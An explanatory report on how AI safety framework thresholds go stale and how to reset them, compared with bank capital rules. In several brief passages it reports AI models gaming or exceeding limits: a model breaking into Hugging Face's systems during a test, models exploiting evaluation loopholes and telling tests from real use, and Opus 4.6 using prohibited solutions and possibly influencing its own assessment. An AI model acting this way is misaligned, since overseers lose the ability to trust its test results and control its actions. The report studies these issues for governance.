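# How to keep the thresholds in AI safety frameworks up to date, with lessons from banking supervision

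## What thresholds are, in AI safety frameworks and in banking

In AI safety, a threshold is a stated level that obliges somebody to act once an AI model reaches it. Companies that build the most capable models set thresholds in published safety documents, and legislators set them in statutes. The level may measure how much computing went into a model, what the model can do, or how likely it is to cause serious harm. The required action may be tighter security, a later release or a halt to training. Because models improve within months, an unchanged threshold can stop matching the danger it was meant to address, and this report calls such a threshold stale. Bank supervisors have had a similar problem since the 1980s with the levels that determine how large a cushion against losses a bank needs.

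OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for a model's skill at attacking computer systems. Critical means, roughly, that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI had committed to halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical. It did not fully halt development, but paused the work on Astra that fell short of new security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework. On September 1,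 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released Astra on September 3 with a *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold worked as an alarm for Astra, but it worked less well at separating safe models from dangerous ones. Earlier that summer, a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical, so the model in the break-in was below that threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

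### Frontier models and if-then commitments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which capabilities or risks of such models call for which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 there were twelve. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds.

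Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain precautions before going further if a model can do a certain thing. People who disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive can still agree now on what to do when they come. Developers also don't have to take heavy precautions with weaker models, which can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. But someone still has to decide whether a model has met the condition, and in a voluntary framework that person works for the company that will have to pay for the precautions.

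### The parts of a threshold

A threshold has five parts: the feared harm, a proxy, a test, a level and an action. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has all five.

The harm is what a framework is meant to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, it worries about attacks on military or industrial systems. Nobody can measure such harm before it happens, so the company tracks a proxy, something measurable that should rise and fall with the danger. For cyberattacks, the proxy is a model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

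A test measures the proxy. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks on known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a newer set of 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While working through the set, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain hostile code, and went from an ordinary account to full control of the operating system.

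The level is the point at which the duty begins, and the action is the duty itself. For Critical, the action is the halt, and the level is reached when a model can either produce working attacks, without human intervention, on previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out entirely new attack strategies from a general goal.

A level is different from the tests used to judge whether a model has reached it. No score on ExploitBench equals Critical, and the definition of that level uses the words "many" and "hardened" rather than a count. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for compliance with Californian and European law, explains that the company compares test results with scores it has fixed in advance. Some tests can show that a model has not reached a new level but cannot show that it has, so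 OpenAI makes the final decision by judging all the evidence. It also allows for a safety margin, a distance between the level that triggers action and the level it thinks dangerous. It has applied this margin by treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, as it did with Astra on August 7.

### Compute, capability and risk

The kind of threshold depends on the proxy it uses. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. The developer must then notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations,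 ten times the EU figure, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and an outsider can check the figure against the hardware used and the hours it ran. But two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in what they can do. California and the EU therefore use compute to decide where their rules apply, and then look for finer thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites California's requirement that large developers publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. It also cites the EU's code of practice, whose signatories promise to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

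A capability threshold concerns what a model can do or help a person do. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. This threshold is based on the idea of uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than without it. Uplift has to be measured against a baseline, and OpenAI fixes the baseline for its own biological threshold as the tools available in 2021.

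A risk threshold would state how likely a harm of a given size is allowed to be. This is closest to what everyone cares about, but developers have only partly specified such thresholds. The nearest current example is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It gives figures for the severity of the harm but not for its likelihood. OpenAI also defines severe harm differently in its Preparedness Framework, where the figures are far higher, by a factor of more than a hundred for the dollar amount.

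### Current frameworks of three developers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in 2026. OpenAI judged Astra by the wording of its April 2025 framework while it prepared changes to that framework. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has "critical capability levels" for severe risks. The 2026 version added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear earlier.

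| Developer | Version | Subjects of the thresholds | What follows a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Anthropic's own plan, beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | At High, stronger security and, for misuse risks, safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
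| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment | Security and deployment measures, then a judgment on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The "then" half varies more than the "if" half. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if one developer paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Google likewise allows its staff to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from other available models, when they decide whether a release for outside use is acceptable.

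Google also builds a safety margin into its testing by setting an "alert threshold" below each critical level. The alert threshold is low enough to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google investigates. The company expects alert thresholds to change, and may move one if the model is far from the critical level and the risk is still acceptable.

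Few of the other thresholds are numerical. The main exceptions concern AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. Doubling here means two years' progress in one, so if computing and algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate is 81-fold (9 × 9). OpenAI sets its corresponding Critical level at a generation of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The two companies fear much the same thing, but OpenAI's threshold requires a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic's a twofold one.

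A number does not by itself settle whether a threshold has been met. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but said this was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows a decision based on expectations, but an outsider cannot check an expectation the way they can check a count of operations.

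Developers tend to define thresholds in words rather than numbers. METR found only two companies, xAI and Magic, that relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say precisely in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young.

### Capital, risk weights and bank supervisors

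Banking is a useful comparison because its supervisors have spent nearly four decades setting, testing, revising and sometimes dropping numerical triggers for a danger they cannot observe directly. AI developers have only a few years of such experience. Bank losses are common enough to count, unlike catastrophic AI harms, but the banking record still shows what happens to a trigger once people stand to gain or lose money from it.

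A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people. Suppose it has made $100 million of loans, using $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders. The shareholders' $8 million is the bank's capital, the part of its funding that it has no obligation to pay back. This money is lent out along with the deposits rather than kept in a vault. If borrowers fail to repay $5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay $10 million, the bank owes its depositors more than it has, and frightened customers may start withdrawing money from other banks too. Shareholders often prefer to keep capital low because the same profit on less of their own money is a higher return, while depositors or taxpayers bear part of the cost of a failure. Governments therefore require banks to have a minimum amount of capital.

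A flat minimum would treat a government bond like a loan to a struggling restaurant. Risk weights deal with this: each is a percentage by which an asset counts when a bank works out its requirement. The first international agreement, in 1988, gave the debt of most rich countries' governments a weight of 0%, home mortgages 50% and ordinary company loans 100%. The capital ratio is capital divided by the weighted total, and the minimum was 8%. Take a bank with $100 million in each of those three classes and $12 million of capital:

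12 ÷ (0 + 50 + 100) = 12 ÷ 150 = 8%

The bank only just passes. If it sells its government bonds and lends the proceeds to companies, the weighted total rises to $250 million and the ratio falls to 4.8%, though the bank is no bigger and has lost no money. If instead the rule-makers cut the mortgage weight from 50% to 35%, the original bank's weighted total falls to $135 million and its ratio rises to 8.9%, even though its borrowers are no more likely to repay.

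A capital threshold in banking has the same five parts. The harm is a bank failure that spreads, the proxy is the capital ratio, the test is a calculation from the bank's accounts, and the level in 1988 was 8%. The action can range from limiting dividends to closing the bank.

The 1988 agreement came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that agrees on common minimum standards. These standards have no legal force until a country or bloc writes them into its own rules. Supervisors enforce those rules. They are public authorities, such as the Federal Reserve in the United States and the Prudential Regulation Authority in Britain, that license banks, inspect their books and can order them to raise capital. A supervisor can also require a particular bank to hold more capital than the minimum when it thinks the ratio understates that bank's risk.

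## How a threshold goes stale

A threshold is stale when its wording has not changed but it no longer separates the cases that need the action it triggers from those that do not, as it once did. A dangerous model may fall below the threshold and go without safeguards, or models that pose no special danger may land above it and use up money and attention. Even a new threshold missorts some cases, so it is useful to compare its errors now with its errors at the start.

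People who want to move a threshold have a reason to call it stale even when it isn't. The threshold may have sorted models badly from the start, in which case it was always wrong, or it may still sort them well but have become inconvenient because a model somebody wants to release has reached it. Outsiders often can't tell these cases from real staleness.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on the model's testing published with its release, describes an ambiguous case. In one trial, experts used the model to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had planned to treat an average below 4.5 failures as an important warning sign. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people face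 when carrying out a complex protocol in the lab. If so, 4.5 was wrong from the start. But the change also made the warning harder to trigger, and the group using the previous model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6 failures, only about one above the old threshold. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6, which was above both thresholds, so the change didn't affect that result.

Any of a threshold's five parts, from the harm to the action, can go out of date while the others hold.

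### The proxy drifts from the risk

Compute thresholds show this most plainly because they consist of a single number. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute, through better algorithms and better data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that once cost C operations costs C ÷ g^t after t years. Take a threefold yearly fall and a capability that cost 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. After three years it costs

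10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

A developer could then build a model as capable as those the EU had in mind with less than 4% of the compute that triggers the duty.

Threefold a year is a cautious estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. It concludes that regulators would have to lower a compute threshold once developers could train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He gives it in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how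 fast the minimum compute used to reach each level of capability fell and averages the results using subjective weights.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Whose figure | Cost of a 10^25 capability after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Ho, low end | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | *The Closing Window*, low end | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Ho, best guess | 10^24 | 10^22 |
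| 50-fold | Ho, high end | 2 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^19 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The figures in the last column vary too widely for anyone to write a yearly reduction into law with confidence. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often don't disclose training compute, and models reach the top scores on benchmarks too quickly for those benchmarks to show a long trend. One critic argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than an estimate in one of Ho's earlier papers.

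*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growing compute budgets may explain most of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency. The paper compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In the results that Epoch AI reproduces, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Because budgets grew about fourfold a year, an advantage that grows with scale would look like steady progress over time. If budgets stopped growing, the yearly fall in cost might slow. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

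A threshold on training compute also leaves out the compute that a model uses while answering. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more compute on intermediate steps before it answers. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, models that reason this way were as big an improvement on some benchmarks as the Transformer had been. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

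Copying a model's capabilities takes even less compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. At that ratio, distilling a model at the EU threshold would take 3 × 10^23 operations, so a single round of distillation would reduce the compute needed by about as much as three years of drift at the threefold rate. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, though, and the ratio may not carry over to larger models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), in its list of what such thresholds miss, notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically needs less than 1% of the original compute.

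The same fixed number can also come to cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. It warned that these numbers could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. If the 10^25 threshold was meant to pick out the few most advanced models, it will be stale by then, because most of the 165 will no longer be among them. But if it marks an absolute level of danger, it is not stale, and all 165 models need to be assessed.

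### The tests saturate

Developers use rule-out tests to show that a model is below a capability threshold. These tests are easier than the tasks the threshold describes, so a model that fails them almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability. A pass proves much less, since a model can do well on short tasks and still be unable to do the whole job. Rule-out tests are therefore useful only while models fail them. Once a model passes nearly all of them, the tests have saturated, and the developer can no longer show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

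Anthropic reached this point with its AI R&D-4 threshold, which it used until it rewrote its policy in February 2026. A model met the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Anthropic would then have to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. The model's *System Card* (2025) still placed it below the threshold, partly because none of 18 employees who used it heavily thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. But the company wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

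Three months later, Opus 4.6 saturated most of the automated tests. On one task, it made machine-learning code run 427 times as fast. The bar was 300 times, which Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work. The model used an experimental scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, which more than doubled its result with the standard one. A model can therefore look safely below a bar just because nobody has yet built a good enough scaffold for it. Oddly, Opus 4.6 stayed just under the bar on a set of programming problems meant for a lower threshold, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 when the bar was 22.5.

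Anthropic based its decision on Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

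METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. The lowest answer on Anthropic's employee questionnaire was "unlikely", defined as a chance under 50%, so even 16 such answers would leave room for a considerable risk. The questionnaire also included a statement that it was a main input to the decision. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted never directly said that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. METR based its agreement largely on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research. Those months of use are good evidence, but they are not available on the day a model is released.

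Anthropic dealt with the problem by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had met the threshold. This works for actions that are a small enough burden to apply to every model, such as writing a report, but not for a halt in development.

Slower tests don't necessarily help. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

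The new policy has a different threshold for AI research, which is also proving hard to apply. In July 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Tests may now become outdated sooner too. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3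 to 3 times. At twice the rate, a test that would have been useful for another year is useful for only six months.

### The comparison point ages

The baseline for measuring uplift can also go out of date. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't count AI released since then as part of the baseline.

Suppose a novice with 2021 tools has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing some dangerous task, each year's models multiply that chance by 1.5, and the threshold is a doubling of the baseline chance. If the developer keeps the 2021 baseline, models cross the threshold in the second year (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). Every later model of that strength also crosses it, including one that adds nothing to what people can already download. If the developer instead updates the baseline each year, the ratio is always 1.5 and no model crosses the threshold,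 although the novice's chance rises more than elevenfold in six years.

A fixed baseline therefore leads to false alarms, but given the size of the harms, these are easier to defend than the dangers a moving baseline would miss. However, a threshold that every new model crosses no longer distinguishes between models and becomes a general rule for all of them. That may be the right rule, in which case the developer could adopt it openly. A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against, because a fair control group would have to work without any of the AI help that people now take for granted.

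The doubled pace in Anthropic's current threshold for AI research also has a baseline, which version 3 gave as "2018 – 2024 AI progress". In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could take the doubling to mean researchers' productivity, and that version 3.1 clarified that it meant the overall rate of progress in capabilities. The choice of years matters because if the pace has already doubled and someone resets the baseline to the recent pace, the threshold would require four times the original speed.

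Even a human baseline can move as models improve. In the Opus 4.6 survey, the median staff estimate was that the model had doubled their output. If the entry-level researcher in the old threshold works with Claude all day, each new model raises the standard that the next one has to meet.

### The theory of harm changes

A threshold rests on assumptions about how harm would occur. If those assumptions change, the threshold may describe a capability that is no longer the most important one. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described a model that could raise a second-tier national bioweapons program to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one. Anthropic admitted in 2025 that it had a limited understanding of the actors involved and of how a model's abilities would translate into real danger, partly because it lacked access to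 restricted information.

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better. By the time it tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the threshold depended on whether a model could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic now regards as the limiting factor in developing such weapons. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not. The old and new versions of the threshold can give different answers about the same model. A country that already employs the experts might gain a lot from a model that is fast and has broad knowledge but can't replace them, while a group with money but no experts would gain little from it.

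Automated research is harder to classify. METR objected that AI could greatly speed up AI progress without fully automating anyone's job, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Events have supported this objection. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, while Anthropic was still reporting that its models were not close to substituting for its researchers. The AI R&D-4 wording would not have covered such a speed-up, but that was also true in 2025, so the threshold was arguably wrong from the start and only looked stale once the pace picked up.

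A set of thresholds can also go stale because it leaves out a risk. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks when Opus 4.6 saturated all of the company's cyber tests, scoring about 100% on the Cybench benchmark. The company said it would build harder tests and strengthen its monitoring, though no threshold in the policy required it to.

### The action becomes unworkable or was never specified

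Anthropic's first policy, written in 2023, described the safeguards for the nearer levels in detail but deliberately left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. In February 2026, the safeguards for its highest research threshold, AI R&D-5, were still incomplete. The threshold required security good enough to stop states from stealing a model. Anthropic also expected to need much stronger safeguards, but had not set them out as detailed commitments. If a model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had little guidance beyond security.

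Other actions turned out to be too demanding. Anthropic cited a RAND report on model security, which describes its top standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and probably requiring help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined their purpose. Instead, it separated its own plan from its recommendations for the industry.

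It is hard here to tell staleness from inconvenience. A security standard is unworkable if nobody can meet it, but if a company can't meet it while also keeping up with its competitors, the standard is inconvenient and the company can still pause. Anthropic gave reasons of both kinds. It pointed to RAND's technical judgment, and also to requirements that are "very hard to meet unilaterally" and to a political climate hostile to regulation. OpenAI faced a similar choice over Astra when it paused part of the work instead of all of it. In such cases the threshold may still be at the right level, and changing it because the required action is too burdensome would also remove the warning it provides.

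### Gaming the measure

A threshold can also go stale because people know it exists, which none of the causes described so far require. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and it is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Banks, for example, favored assets whose risk weights understated their risk.

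Developers may respond to a compute threshold in the same way. To stay below it, they can distill a larger model, reuse an existing one or shift spending from training models to running them. These methods also save money, so when a model falls just under the threshold, an outsider can't easily tell whether its developer was avoiding the rule or trying to cut costs.

Developers have reasons to want both high and low scores on capability tests. High scores attract customers, and Ho notes that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without a matching gain in real work. Such tuning makes a model look more dangerous than it is. But when a high score could trigger a costly safeguard, a developer has a reason to prefer a low one, and can get it without cheating, by putting less effort into drawing out the model's best performance.

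A model can distort the results of its own tests, which a bank's loan book cannot do. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. In the code speed-up tests, Opus 4.6 repeatedly used solutions that the instructions prohibited. Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it and to analyze the results. The company found no sign that the model had dangerous goals and did not consider the risk significant in this instance, but it acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own assessment.

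Gaming needs a different remedy from drift. Lowering a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would make up for some years of progress in algorithms, but a developer that had been staying just under the old threshold could do the same with the new one.

### How to check a threshold for staleness

The definition of staleness suggests a check that works for most thresholds:

1. Choose about ten models on both sides of the line. Half should date from when the threshold took effect, and half should be recent.
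2. Ask people who understand the harm, and who would bear none of the cost, which of the models need the action. Don't tell them how the threshold classifies each one.
3. Classify the same models using the threshold's own wording and tests.
4. Compare the two lists, separately for the old models and the recent ones.

A threshold is stale if the list of models that cross it matches the list of models that experts say need the action for the old models but not for the recent ones. If the lists disagree for both groups, the threshold was wrong from the start. If they agree for both, it is not stale, and any complaint about it is about the burden it imposes. If the experts can't say which models need the action, the theory of harm or the action itself needs work. If nobody can tell whether the recent models cross the threshold, the tests have saturated.

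Ranking models by the proxy, such as training compute, shows whether a new number can fix a stale threshold. If the more dangerous models still rank higher, the threshold is in the wrong place and can be moved. If that order has broken down, moving the threshold won't fix the problem. For example, GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train, so any compute threshold set between the two would cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

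## Setting the number

One way to set a new or revised threshold is to decide how much harm is tolerable and work back to the capability that would cause more. Bank supervisors used this method when they rewrote their capital rules in the early 2000s, although they also adjusted the formula to take account of the capital that banks already had to hold. AI researchers have described the method in detail, but developers have made little use of it.

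### From tolerable harm to a trigger

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three steps for setting a capability threshold. A developer or regulator first sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's capabilities to that harm. Last, it looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards. That level becomes the threshold, and a developer whose model reaches it must add the safeguards.

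Some industries already have figures for the first step. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Aviation regulators can draw on accident data and well-understood failures. AI has little accident data and few well-understood failures, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

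An example with invented figures shows how the steps work. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. That makes 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. A government decides to tolerate at most 0.01 extra attacks a year, or one more per century. If a model multiplies each group's chance of success by u, the limit is

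20 × 0.001 × (u − 1) ≤ 0.01, so u ≤ 1.5

The developer would need safeguards for any model that gives more than 1.5 times uplift. But suppose the analysts missed most of the groups, and there are really 200 attempts a year. Then

200 × 0.001 × (u − 1) ≤ 0.01, so u ≤ 1.05

The government's tolerance hasn't changed, but the permitted increase in the chance of success has fallen from 50% to 5%. An error in estimating the chance of success has the same effect.

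| Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | Attacks a year without AI | Highest tolerable uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 6 times |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1.5 times |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 1.05 times |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 1.005 times |

A limit of 1.5 in a framework would be less precise than it looks, because it depends on a guess about the number of attempts, and nobody has a full count of failed plots. Developers also couldn't test for it directly. An ordinary trial would need about 78,000 people in each group to tell a 0.15% chance of success from a 0.1% chance, and more than 6 million in each to detect the 1.05 limit. Both figures assume a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect. Developers therefore use easier, partial tasks instead.

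The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't change how many groups attempt an attack. If the model encouraged ten more groups to try, the total would rise to 30 × 0.001 = 0.03 attacks a year, which would use up the whole tolerance even if the model didn't improve any group's chance of success.

The same calculation can include safeguards. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the capability that makes a model potentially dangerous from the conditions under which a developer may still release it. Suppose a model gives threefold uplift, over the 1.5 limit, but its safeguards keep 80% of attackers from getting any help. Of 20 attempts a year, 4 then have a 0.3% chance of success and 16 still have 0.1%, for a total of 0.028 expected successful attacks. The limit is 0.03, so the developer could release the model. With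 200 attempts, the total is 0.28 and the limit is 0.21, so the same safeguards would not be enough.

It also matters whether the tolerance covers one model or all of them. If five models each add 0.01 attacks a year, the total increase is five times what the government meant to allow. The forum calls this "risk creep" and cites it as a drawback of judging each model only by its marginal risk.

Despite these problems, the calculation shows which guess matters most. In this case, money would do more good if spent on a better count of attempts than on a more precise uplift trial. The calculation also puts different dangers in the same units. Koessler and colleagues point out that without it, a developer may unknowingly set its cyber threshold at a much higher level of risk than its biological one. They also found that developers tended to ask whether a capability could cause a catastrophe rather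 than how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict.

More elaborate risk models are now available. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method and applies it to cyberattacks. It warns that a capability of little concern alone may push the risk too high when combined with another. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain estimates so that changing one updates the rest. An analyst could enter a range of 20 to 200 attempts into such a network and get back a range of limits. That range would reflect the uncertainty better than the single figure of 1.5, but somebody would still have to choose a level within it.

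Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds until the estimates improve.

### The formula for bank capital

Banks have the data that the attack example lacks. Under the Basel II agreement of 2004, a bank could, with its supervisor's approval, replace the fixed risk weights with weights calculated from its own estimates of its borrowers' risk. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the formula for these "internal ratings-based" (IRB) weights.

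A bank expects some losses in an ordinary year, and covers them through the interest it charges and the money it sets aside. It needs capital for the bad years. The formula estimates a loan's losses in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse, subtracts the ordinary losses, and requires capital for the difference:

K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)

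K is the capital required, as a share of the loan. The last column below gives values for an invented loan to a large company.

| Term | Meaning | Who supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Chance that the borrower defaults within a year, in normal conditions | The bank | 1% |
| LGD | Share of the loan that the bank loses after a default, in a downturn | The bank in the advanced version, otherwise the rules | 45% |
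| R | How closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy | A formula set by the Committee | 0.193 |
| 0.999 | Share of years in which the capital should be enough | The Committee | 99.9% |
| G | Turns a probability into a position on the bell curve | Mathematics | G(1%) = −2.33; G(99.9%) = 3.09 |
| N | Turns a position back into a probability | Mathematics | N(−1.08) = 14.0% |
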